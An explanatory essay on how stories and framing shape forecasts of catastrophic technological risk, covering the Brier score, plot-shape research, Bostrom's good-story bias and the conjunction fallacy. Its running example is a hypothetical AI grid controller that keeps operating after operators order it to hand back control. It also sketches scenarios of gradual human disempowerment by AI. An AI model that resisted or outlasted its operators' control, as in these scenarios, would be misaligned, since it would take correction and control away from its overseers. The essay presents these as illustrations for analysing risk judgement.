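# How stories shape forecasts and judgements of catastrophic technological risk

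## What does it mean to judge a technological risk by a story?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers discuss nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) in these terms. The worst outcomes have no record of past cases, so people often judge how likely they are from an account of how they would happen. Psychologists, forecasting researchers and communication scholars have each studied part of this habit, asking whether presenting a danger as a story changes what people believe about it, and when that change is an error.

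### One accident, told three ways

Suppose a utility lets an AI system balance supply and demand on a regional electricity grid. One January night the operators command the system to hand back control, but it goes on switching lines for eleven minutes. A blackout follows, and fourteen people die in the cold. Investigators find that a software update had changed the format of the hand-back command, so the system discarded it as invalid. A night engineer had muted an alarm that went off too often. The vendor had skipped a round of tests to deliver before a rival firm, which is about to install a similar system in the next region.

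A journalist could write this up as a rebellion, in which people ordered the machine to stop, it carried on, and everything outside those eleven minutes is background. A reader of this version will expect a more capable system to resist harder next time. The natural remedy is then a cut-off switch that no software can override, or a ban on letting such systems run grids.

When the same night is told as a race, the story begins months earlier, in the meeting where the vendor dropped the tests. The machine hardly matters in this version. The reader expects the rival to drop its tests too. A better switch doesn't seem to help, because the firm that pauses to fit one loses the contract, so the remedy seems to be a rule that binds both firms.

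A reporter who has spent time with accident investigators might instead describe a series of small failures: the changed format, the muted alarm and the missing test, none of which could have caused a blackout alone. This version has no villain and little climax. It leads the reader to expect more accidents, most of them minor and none quite like this one, and it suggests dull remedies such as format checks and alarms that engineers do not want to mute.

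None of these versions needs a false statement, although "refused" would be a stretch for a program that discarded a badly formatted command. They differ in what the writer selected. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause and commended US support for the other side as the remedy. Entman also held that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes. In the case of the grid accident, someone who had read only the rebellion version would have no reason to ask about the alarm.

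A narrative frame presents facts as a story, with actors, causes, a turning point and an ending. Writers seldom invent one from nothing. Entman described culture as a stock of commonly invoked frames, and stories about technology seem to draw on a small number of familiar forms. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

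### Wording, story and the narrative fallacy

The best-known framing experiment, which contains almost no story, tested gain-and-loss framing, in which the same outcomes are described as either gains or losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group,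 only 22% chose the first programme. Saving 200 out of 600 people and losing 400 out of 600 are the same outcome, so the students' preferences had followed the wording.

Communication researchers call such pairs equivalence frames. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes them from emphasis frames, which highlight different aspects of an issue. The rebellion and the race are emphasis frames. The two groups in the disease problem had logically identical information, so a difference between their choices is suspicious, whereas a reader of the race version has learned about the dropped tests and may have good reason to think differently. Tversky and Kahneman also told everyone the probabilities and measured what people chose, so their result is no evidence that a story changes the probability a person would estimate.

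Brugman reported the objection that even a choice between equivalence frames, which are logically equivalent wordings, can convey information, such as whether the speaker favours a policy. If that is true of choosing between "two-thirds support it" and "one-third opposes it", it is much more true of a writer's choice to present an accident as a rebellion.

In *The Black Swan*, the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb called our limited ability to look at a sequence of facts without weaving an explanation into it the "narrative fallacy". In the passage reproduced in LessWrong's *Narrative fallacy*, he granted that explanations make facts easier to remember, but said they can do harm by giving us a false impression of understanding. His definition concerns facts that people already have, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the same habit makes estimates of future events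 less accurate.

### Scenarios, forecasts and how to score them

A scenario describes one possible course of future events, with or without a probability, such as "The controller keeps the grid and the blackout spreads to three countries." A forecast is a claim about the future that includes a probability and that someone can later check against what happened, such as "There is a 5% chance that an AI-controlled grid will cut off more than a million customers before 2031."

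People have long disagreed about what a probability such as the 5% means. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguished two answers in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of how researchers quantify existential hazards. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often an event has occurred in repeated observations. On the Bayesian view, it is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior, the probability they held before looking at the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Studies of existential risk mostly use Bayesian probabilities because there are no repeated observations of extinction.

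The base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. If similar controllers had run for 400 grid-years and caused two large blackouts, the base rate would be one per 200 grid-years. A sensible forecaster would start from that rate and then ask how this grid differs.

To tell good forecasts from bad ones, forecasters need a score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that now bears his name while he was working at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event the usual modern version takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result:

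- The forecast is 70% for rain and it rains: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- The forecast is 70% for rain and it stays dry: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

A forecaster's score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Brier's original formula also adds the equal squared error for "no rain". This doubles every score, so his scale runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

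Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Lower scores are better, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

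The score, on which lower is better, also shows how useful a base rate is. Brier illustrated it with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten days. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another and gave the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Someone who said there was no chance of rain every time would have been right on seven days but scored 0.60.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Brier also checked this, in a longer series of 85 forecasts. Those that gave rain a chance of 80% or more were overconfident, since it rained only about half the time. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because a forecaster who gives the base rate every day can be perfectly calibrated without showing which days are more likely to be rainy.

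### Why new technologies invite stories

Unlike weather forecasters, people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a new technology don't have thousands of cases to learn from and can't check their estimates the next morning.

The main difficulty, according to Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), is that there has been no human extinction event, so nobody can establish how often such events occur. Estimating how extinction relates to events that are on record, such as nuclear near misses, also takes some subjective judgement. The record can also mislead. An asteroid strike with a true chance of 0.4% a year has about a 67% chance of not happening in a given century, so a hundred quiet years could lead an analyst to underestimate the danger. Beard and colleagues, who discussed this example, noted that near misses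 can correct part of the error but cannot correct for catastrophes that would have left no one to record them.

Another problem is that forecasters of catastrophe get little feedback. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". For smaller catastrophes, the outcome may not be known until decades after the forecast, and a warning can change the outcome. Rowe and Beard pointed out that if people overestimate a danger, they are likely to work harder to prevent it, which makes it less likely. If the catastrophe then does not happen, an observer cannot easily tell whether the warning was mistaken or helped prevent it.

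That leaves judgement. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Even a formal model can leave much to judgement. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the danger of a pandemic from laboratory research on modified influenza viruses, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, almost entirely because they read the historical data differently.

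When evidence is sparse, as Beard and colleagues observed, the prior counts for a great deal, because there is too little data to correct a poor one. A person might get that prior from a story, such as a vivid account of a machine that will not stop. Honest numerical estimates may do little to counter it. Rowe and Beard cited an estimate, held with 90% confidence, that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They worried that people would take so wide a range as a sign that little is known and ignore the risk, even though the high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention.

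### Three tests for distortion

A story can change someone's mind without distorting their judgement. Calling its influence a distortion requires a standard, and research on judgement has two well-known ones. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, summarised the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between them. A judgement meets coherence criteria if it obeys logic or some other formal model, and correspondence criteria if it is accurate about events in the world. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, argued that researchers have since stretched both ideas and caused confusion, so the tests are best kept narrow.

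**Incoherence** means that a judgement breaks the laws of probability. Imagine a reader of all three accounts of the blackout who puts the chance that the main cause was a machine out of control at 50%, commercial rivalry at 40% and accumulated small failures at 40%. Only one of them can be the main cause, so the chances should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 130%. The conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, is also a form of incoherence. The test is meant for individuals, and a group's median answers can fail it even when every member is coherent. Suppose three experts put the chance of some technology at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of disaster given the technology at 90%, 50% and 10%. Each expert is coherent, with an overall chance of disaster of 9%, 25% and 9%. The group's median for disaster is 9%,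 but multiplying its two other medians gives 25%. Beard and colleagues warned of this mismatch in surveys about superintelligence.

**Inaccuracy** means that a judgement scores badly against outcomes on a measure such as the Brier score. One bad outcome is weak evidence of inaccuracy, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. To attribute inaccuracy to the story, a researcher would have to show that people who relied on it scored worse than comparable people who did not.

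**Insensitivity** means that a person's belief changes when the evidence has not. Researchers can test for it by giving two randomly chosen groups the same facts in different narrative frames and asking both for a probability. Keeping the facts the same is hard, because a story may alert a reader to a route to disaster she had not considered, and she would be right to revise her estimate. In the grid example, researchers could make the test fair by giving every reader the investigators' full list before anyone reads about a rebellion or a race.

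For an event that has never happened, the tests for incoherence and insensitivity can be used today because they need only people's answers, but the accuracy test cannot. Beard and colleagues concluded that nobody can calibrate experts' skill at predicting existential catastrophes. As a partial substitute, they suggested that a person's success in predicting short-term AI milestones might be some evidence of how good their longer-term predictions are, but someone could be excellent at predicting next year's test results and hopeless at predicting the fate of civilisation. Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. A forecaster who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% every year is predicting a 63% chance of one over a century, while a forecaster who says 0.01% is predicting a chance of about 1%. If the century passes without a catastrophe, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and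 0.00000001, both almost perfect.

Neither of the two remaining tests can establish how likely a catastrophe is. A person's beliefs can be perfectly coherent whether they put the chance at 1% or 60%. And if two groups with identical facts answer 5% and 20%, the story has influenced someone's answer, but the gap doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

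## How few story forms are there, and which dangers do not fit them?

A story form is a plot pattern that recurs across many stories, such as the creation that turns on its maker. If people judge new dangers partly by the stories they know, and those stories follow a handful of forms, then dangers that fit the forms may get too much attention and others too little. The strength of this argument depends on whether only a few plots exist, or whether there are plenty but nearly all of them leave out the same kinds of cause.

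### Rival counts of the basic plots

Writers have counted basic plots for more than a century without agreeing on a number. Reagan (2017), in *Towards a science of human stories*, listed counts of three by William Foster-Harris, seven by Christopher Booker, twenty by Ronald Tobias and thirty-six by Georges Polti.

Booker and Polti reached different totals partly because they counted different things. Booker's seven plots each cover a whole story: killing a monster, rags to riches, the quest, voyage and return, comedy, tragedy and rebirth. Polti counted dramatic situations, such as adultery or conflict with a god, and one play can contain several, so his total of thirty-six is not directly comparable with Booker's seven. He also split the situations into 323 variants, according to *THEaiTRE* (2020), a paper on writing plays by computer.

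The survey *A guided journey through non-interactive automatic story generation* (2021) points out that even Booker's whole plots are not mutually exclusive. For example, someone could classify the rebellion version of the grid accident as a story about killing a monster, or as a tragedy if the main characters are operators who trusted the system too much.

The same survey describes how Gervás, León and Méndez tried to translate the plot lists of Booker, Tobias and Polti into a common vocabulary, using the 31 narrative functions that Vladimir Propp had identified in Russian folk tales. Some of Booker's and Tobias's plots were too general for Propp's functions, others worked only if different characters took over a role partway through, and some of Polti's situations had no direct match. The three lists should have translated more cleanly if they were rough descriptions of the same underlying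 set of plots.

The lists may also be culturally narrow. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool for writers, describes many of the standard structures as characteristically Western and gives *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part structure common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean storytelling, as an alternative.

So the number depends heavily on how finely whoever is counting divides the stories. The lists are all short, but this is weak evidence that there are few story forms, because people who classify plots set out to write short lists.

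### Six shapes in 1,327 books

Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, tried to classify stories by calculation instead of a person's judgement. They took the idea from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. In a rejected master's thesis, he had proposed that one could draw any story as a line on a graph, with time along the bottom and the characters' fortune, from ill to great, up the side. Vonnegut thought a computer could handle such shapes.

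The team started with roughly 50,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They kept English books of 20,000 to 100,000 words that had more than 40 downloads and a library classification for fiction, and dropped those with words such as "poems" or "collection" in the title. That left 1,327 books.

Next they needed a line for each book. They used a dictionary in which online workers had rated words for happiness from 1 to 9, with about 50 ratings per word. "Laughter" has a score of 8.50, for example, and "hospital" 3.50. The score for a passage is the average over the words in the dictionary, weighted by how often each appears:

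*h* = Σ *h*(*w*) *f*(*w*) / Σ *f*(*w*)

Here *h*(*w*) is a word's rating and *f*(*w*) is the number of times it occurs. If a passage contained "laughter" three times and "hospital" once, and no other rated words, it would score 7.25. Reagan and colleagues computed this score for a window of 10,000 words, then moved the window in small steps to the end of the book, computing the score again at each step. They chose such a long window because dictionary methods usually do worse than chance on single sentences. A window this long misses short episodes, and they give Harry Potter's first kiss with Ginny as an example.

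They then looked for common shapes in three ways.

The main method was singular value decomposition, a standard technique for breaking a table of numbers into simple patterns. Each book's arc, minus its average, becomes one row of a matrix *A*. The technique rewrites *A* as *WV*ᵀ, where the rows of *V*ᵀ are basic curves called modes and *W* records how much of each mode each book contains. The first mode is the single curve that accounts for the most variation between books. Each later mode accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and must be mathematically at right angles to the modes before it. A book can contain a positive or negative amount of a mode, so each mode gives two shapes, and the first three modes give six arcs. Mode 1 was a slope, either rising or falling. Mode 2 was a single dip or hump, and mode 3 had two bends.

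The team also tried hierarchical clustering, which starts with each book in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Finally, they trained a self-organising map, a small neural network whose 64 nodes start with random arcs and gradually come to resemble the arcs of real books.

| Arc | Shape | Share of books closest to it (decomposition) | Share of books (clustering) | On the self-organising map? |
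|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | 10.0% | 5% | yes |
| Tragedy | fall | 30.7% | 32% | yes |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | 11.2% | 30% | yes |
| Icarus | rise, fall | 12.9% | none given | yes |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | 5.5% | none given | no |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | 10.5% | 31% | yes |

Reagan and colleagues concluded that all three methods supported the same six arcs, but about 19% of the books were closest to a more complicated mode. They gave cluster shares for only four arcs, and the map had five. The methods also divided the books very differently, with "man in a hole" accounting for 11% by one count and 30% by another. Tragedy is the only arc with nearly the same share in both counts.

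### How much weight the six arcs can bear

To check that the shapes weren't an accident of the method, the team repeated the analysis on scrambled versions of the books. The scrambled texts had only 45% as much variation as the real ones and formed much less distinct clusters. So real books do have emotional ups and downs that random words lack, but it doesn't follow that there are six kinds.

The decomposition itself may also produce misleadingly simple shapes. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) warned neuroscientists that methods of this family optimise for particular statistical features and can produce simple-looking patterns that mislead. The warning seems to apply to novels too. Scores from overlapping windows change gradually, so every arc is smooth. Smooth curves differ most obviously in their overall slope, then usually in a single bend,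 and then in two bends. A collection of random walks, which are lines that wander at random, would probably give a similar series. Comparing the books with random walks would have tested this, but Reagan and colleagues used scrambled text because they wanted to compare the books with writing that had no plot.

The 10,000-word window adds to the problem. It covers half of a 20,000-word book, the shortest allowed, so a hero's misery would have to last for a very long stretch of the text to show up at all.

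A better-known dispute about smoothing concerns a different tool. *SentimentArcs* (2021) recounts that the literary scholar Matthew Jockers proposed in 2014 to detect plots from sentiment, and that scholars including Swafford criticised his method. According to *Can Sentiment Analysis Reveal Structure in a Plotless Novel?* (2019), the main objection was to his use of a Fourier transform, which treats a book as a signal that repeats forever. The end of the curve therefore has to meet the beginning, which distorts the curve of any novel that starts happily and ends in misery. Jockers released a fix in 2016. Reagan and colleagues used a moving average, so this objection does not apply to their work.

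The sample is easier to fault. The team described their books as mostly fictional stories, but the full list in Reagan's thesis includes a *Handy Dictionary of Poetical Quotations*, a history of Victorian literature and only the first of the three volumes of *Oliver Twist*. One of the two books closest to "rags to riches" is a defence of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One of the two closest to "Icarus" is *Battle-Pieces*, Herman Melville's book of Civil War poems. The list also contains one novel twice, under its British title, *The Devil Doctor*, and its American title, *The Return of Dr. Fu-Manchu*. The analysis classed the British edition as an Icarus and the American one as an Oedipus.

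Reagan and colleagues stated the most important limit themselves, which is that an emotional arc "does not give us direct information about the plot". A long fall in mood can come from a murder, a bankruptcy or a plague. They noted that nobody could have worked out the "kill the monster" plot of the Harry Potter series from its arc. The grid accident in the previous section goes from an ordinary night to fourteen deaths whether it is told as a rebellion, a race or a series of small failures, so all three versions could have the same arc. They differ in the causes they mention, which arcs do not record.

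### Cowen's filter

The economist Tyler Cowen's main complaint about stories concerned causes. In a 2009 talk, published online as *[Transcript] Tyler Cowen on Stories*, he called stories a kind of filter. Like any summary, a story keeps some information about events and drops the rest. Cowen also claimed that the filter always lets the same things through.

He said, for example, that people tell stories about good against evil, and that they blame a bad outcome on someone and conclude that "we have to get tough". They also prefer plots to accidents, he said, because a story is about intention, and a film-maker can hardly end by announcing that it was all a big accident. In his view, such stories leave out unintended consequences, what we give up by choosing one option over another, and institutions that arise from many people's actions without anyone having designed them.

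Cowen cited Booker's seven plots in support but told his audience that they didn't have to agree with the list. He was right not to rely on it, because his conclusion doesn't depend on the number of plots. It requires that storytellers regularly omit certain kinds of cause and that their audiences don't learn about those causes elsewhere. If there were 323 plots and every one needed a character who wants something, an audience brought up on all of them would still hear little about muted alarms. Equally, one of only three plots could have room for blind accident. The disagreement between Booker and Polti therefore doesn't weaken Cowen's argument, and a firm count of six would not have helped it much.

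Cowen offered thin evidence. He cited a study in which 51% of people described their lives as a journey, 11% as a battle, and hardly anyone as a mess. That suggests people like to impose order on their lives, but someone can call her life a journey and still know that most of it was luck. One reader of the transcript objected that a story is only a shape, in which a conflict builds and resolves, and that the shape has no bearing on whether the contents are true. Another argued that stories condense experience and help people who have to decide before rigorous evidence arrives. Cowen had already conceded part of this in the talk. He didn't want anyone to throw out their Tolstoy, and he joked that the audience would probably remember his talk as a quest, a rebirth or a tragedy.

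His "always" is too strong, since there are good books about accidents and bureaucracies. "Less often than they occur" would be enough for his argument, and researchers could test it. They could take a hundred accidents with thorough official investigations, sort the causes in each report into deliberate acts and everything else, and count how many of each kind also appear in newspaper stories and films about the accidents. If deliberate acts made up a third of the causes in the reports but two-thirds of those in the films, the difference would measure how strongly film-makers select for deliberate acts.

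### Familiar forms for dangerous technology

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), an early catalogue of ways humanity might end or lose its potential, describes several dangers that could form the basis of a plot. Together with two of the accounts of the grid accident, these dangers provide a working list of familiar story forms. The list does not measure how common each form is.

| Form | Example | What a teller can easily leave out |
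|---|---|---|
| The creation that turns on its maker | Operators order the grid controller to stop and it carries on | The many people who wrote, sold, tested and supervised it |
| The wish granted too literally | A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator | The months of testing in which someone might have noticed, or failed to |
| The villain with a terrible weapon | A tyrant or terrorist makes a doomsday virus | Accidents by people who meant well |
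| The race | Two vendors skip tests to beat each other | Slow changes in what customers and regulators accept |
| The invasion repelled | Heroes defeat an army of robots | Disasters too sudden to fight, or with no survivors |

Bostrom described a real case that fits the villain form badly, because it contains a danger but no one for a hero to defeat. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a modified mousepox that killed every mouse it infected, and even half of the vaccinated ones. The researchers published the result in the open literature, and Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

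In Bostrom's example of the literal wish, the superintelligence kills the person who asked the question, a neat ending shared by many old tales about genies. He used the example to explain that designers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into a final goal. The neat ending doesn't count against his point, but it helps explain why readers remember this example and forget most of the others in the paper, such as a society that can never rebuild because its ancestors used up the easily reached coal and oil.

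### Bostrom's good-story bias

In the same paper Bostrom named the good-story bias, the tendency to overrate futures that make good stories and underrate those that do not. He set it out in a single paragraph, which contains these steps:

1. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction and other entertainment.
2. Suppose that this material shapes their sense of which futures are plausible and realistic.
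3. Writers and film-makers choose futures that are interesting to watch or read about.
4. Interesting futures will then feel familiar, and so more probable than they are.
5. Someone who notices this should lower their probability for exciting futures and raise it for boring ones.

The fourth step follows from the third only if exciting futures are no more probable than others, which is an unstated premise. If entertainers happened to prefer the most likely futures, familiarity would be a good guide to probability.

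Bostrom gave the example of a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without any successor. Hardly anyone has seen such a film, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yet he thought an extinction like this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes repel monsters or robots. In a footnote he wrote that robots of roughly human ability were extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity in a conventional war, though he noted the idea was common in the mass media.

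He expected the correction to move probability from exciting catastrophes to dull ones, and "possibly" to raise the probability of existential catastrophe as a whole. The total could rise even as estimates for exciting disasters fall, because the exciting future in his example is one in which the heroes win, and people who overrate that future also overrate survival.

Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, then decides that stories have made exciting futures feel twice as likely as they should, and dull catastrophes only a third as likely. She halves the probabilities of the exciting futures, triples that of the dull catastrophe, leaves the rest alone, and rescales them all to add up to 100%.

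| Future over the next century | First estimate | After halving or tripling | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exciting threat, and people defeat it | 10% | 5 | 5.2% |
| Exciting catastrophe | 6% | 3 | 3.1% |
| Dull catastrophe | 2% | 6 | 6.3% |
| No serious threat | 82% | 82 | 85.4% |

Her total estimate for catastrophe rose from 8% to 9.4%, but the share from exciting catastrophes fell from three-quarters to a third. If she had been spending her money on defences against robot armies, she should probably move most of it to defences against less exciting dangers.

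Bostrom's "possibly" matters because the total does not have to rise. If she had begun with only 0.5% for a dull catastrophe and 83.5% for no serious threat, the same correction would have cut her total from 6.5% to 4.8%, because tripling a very small number adds less than halving a larger one removes. The factors of two and three are also invented. To use the correction in earnest, a person would need some idea of how strong her own bias was, which the argument does not provide.

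If a danger would make a good film, that is grounds for checking the reasons given for it more carefully, but not for dismissing it. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways the world might end, well above asteroids. He put first a malicious person releasing tiny self-replicating robots, which would make an excellent film plot. He thought such robots would be easier to build than the defences against them, and that careful engineering could prevent most accidents. A reader who disagrees has to answer those reasons. Sceptics who say that arguments about AI resemble science fiction also have to answer the arguments themselves.

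### Do people's intuitions come from fiction?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Bostrom introduced with the word "suppose". The research he reviewed did not settle it. He reported a widespread belief that the public overestimates heavily publicised risks such as plane crashes and murders, but also a recent study that found the data consistent with rational estimates. He added that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would be hard to apply to existential ones. Plane crashes and murders are in the news as well as in films, so overestimates of them would not show that fiction was responsible.

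Storytellers also borrow from experts. Bostrom mentioned two works of fiction about nuclear catastrophe, Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and the film *Dr. Strangelove*. He also reported that President Kennedy was said to have put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, and that the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly considered such a war certain. A cinema-goer in the 1960s who found nuclear war plausible after watching *Dr. Strangelove* may have picked up from the film what some well-informed people believed. If she had then judged nuclear war less likely because it made a good story, she would have moved further from their view.

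To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to randomly assign people to watch either a film about an exciting catastrophe or an unrelated film, then ask both groups some weeks later how probable various catastrophes are. If Bostrom's premise is right, the first group should give higher estimates for the catastrophe in the film, and perhaps lower ones for dull catastrophes. A survey showing that film fans are more worried would not be enough, because worried people may choose such films. Researchers could also compare specialists' estimates inside and outside their fields. A virologist can draw on her laboratory, colleagues and journals to judge what is plausible, so if fiction is the source of the bias, her estimates about viruses should show less of it than her estimates about robots.

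The good-story bias may also change once people know about it. Bostrom made this point about research on risk perception in general, suggesting that the public's biases could shift as people learned from earlier findings. Someone who has read about the good-story bias may already have lowered her estimate of every danger that reminds her of a film, and if she corrects for it again, she will overcorrect.

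### A danger without a turning point

Of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk, the one he called "whimpers" is the hardest to turn into a story. In a whimper, civilisation survives and advances but changes gradually and irrevocably until the things people value have almost or completely disappeared. In his main example, which was evolutionary, future beings compete for resources, and those that spend everything on copying themselves may crowd out those that spend something on art, friendship or fun. A related possibility is a race to colonise space, won by whoever puts all their resources into sending out more probes. Bostrom admitted that the idea was more complicated than most of the others in his paper, but he thought it urgent because choices made soon might commit civilisation to a course that nobody could later change.

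The same pattern could occur faster with AI. In a version of the electricity grid example without a blackout, one utility hands its switching to an AI system because this cuts bills by 3%. Its neighbours do the same when their customers complain about paying more. Control-room staff retire, and the utilities don't train replacements because nobody has needed to run the grid by hand for years. The utilities' systems become too complicated for the regulator's engineers, so the regulator buys an AI system to audit them. After twenty years, people still have the legal right to take back control of the grid but no longer have the ability, and nobody can identify the day they lost that ability.

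Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, both discuss a gradual loss of human control to AI. Dangers like this lack almost everything that the familiar story forms provide. Dozens of organisations act, each for a sensible reason. No one intends the outcome, and there is no scene in which anyone could have stopped it. A novelist would probably invent one, such as an engineer discovering the truth or a regulator trying the off switch and finding that it fails. This would improve the book, but it would teach readers to expect a decisive moment that this kind of danger doesn't have.

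Skilled writers can get round the difficulty. Bostrom cited Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a well-known picture of a world government that permanently halts progress, a subject with little drama. Huxley set the book long after the change was complete and brought in an outsider to be appalled by it. This fits the old saying, quoted by Cowen, that almost every story comes down to a stranger arriving in town. The device lets readers feel how bad the result is, but does little to help them notice such a change while it is happening.

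Most dull hypotheses about the future are wrong, like most exciting ones, so dullness is not a sign of truth. The good-story bias is a reason to give a dull danger only enough extra weight to correct for its neglect. Whether people would lose the ability to run their own grid depends on things like training budgets, how often the systems fail and what regulators require.

Gradual dangers are hard to forecast as well as to dramatise. A forecast needs an outcome that someone can check, and a gradual loss of control over the power grid does not happen on a particular date. A forecaster could instead ask whether at least half of a region's utilities will pass an unannounced drill in 2040 that requires them to run the network by hand for a day. That result could be checked, although a utility that passed on a mild day in May might still fail in January.

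## Why does a detailed story seem more probable than a bare claim?

Each detail a writer adds to a prediction gives it another way to be wrong. "There will be a large blackout before 2031" comes true whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty update. "An automated grid controller will ignore an order to hand back control and cause a large blackout before 2031" comes true only if the blackout happens in that particular way. Yet many people find predictions like the second easier to believe. Psychologists disagree about how often this happens and whether it is a mistake. The question matters for catastrophic risk because most accounts of a catastrophe are full of detail.

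### The conjunction rule

Take any two events, A and B. A can happen with B or without it, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A) equals P(A and B) plus P(A and not B). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A and B) can never be larger than P(A). If 50 out of 1,000 equally likely futures contain a large blackout, and 20 of those also contain a disobedient controller, the bare prediction of a blackout has a probability of 5% and the detailed prediction of both has a probability of 2%. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this the conjunction rule and notes that it holds whether or not the two events are related.

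The rule is easy to forget when B would cause A. If a controller ignored an order, the probability of a blackout might be 60%. But the prediction is that both events happen, so the 60% has to be multiplied by the probability that the controller ignores the order. If that is one in thirty, the probability of the whole prediction is 2%.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested the rule on 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Poland had been under martial law since the previous December. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Everyone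 answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The forecasters who read only about the suspension gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those who also read about the invasion gave the two events together 0.47%, more than three times as much. Two other pairs of questions, one of them for students in Canada, had similar results. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

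| Bare prediction for 1983 | Estimate | Added cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |

The flood comparison is even more lopsided than it looks, because the bare version allowed a flood anywhere in North America.

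Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted herself. One who gave the higher figure could also defend it if the question had alerted her to a likely route to a suspension that she hadn't considered. But her colleagues with the bare question had to estimate the chance of a suspension by any route, including Poland, so their figure should have been at least as high as hers. Either they overlooked an important route or she overrated it. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people might do both, and the experiment cannot separate the two errors, which need opposite corrections. A forecaster who overlooks routes should raise her estimates for bare questions, while one who is too impressed by detail should lower her estimates for detailed ones.

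The forecasters' estimates were probably inconsistent by more than a factor of three. If they believed that half of all suspensions would happen without an invasion of Poland, their estimate of 0.47% for both events together would imply a 0.94% chance of a suspension by any route, nearly seven times the figure they gave.

### Details that fit and details that explain

A detail seems to make a claim more believable when it fits what people already know about someone. Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example was a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by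 the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their idea of a typical case. Linda doesn't resemble a typical bank teller, and adding that she is a feminist makes the description fit her better.

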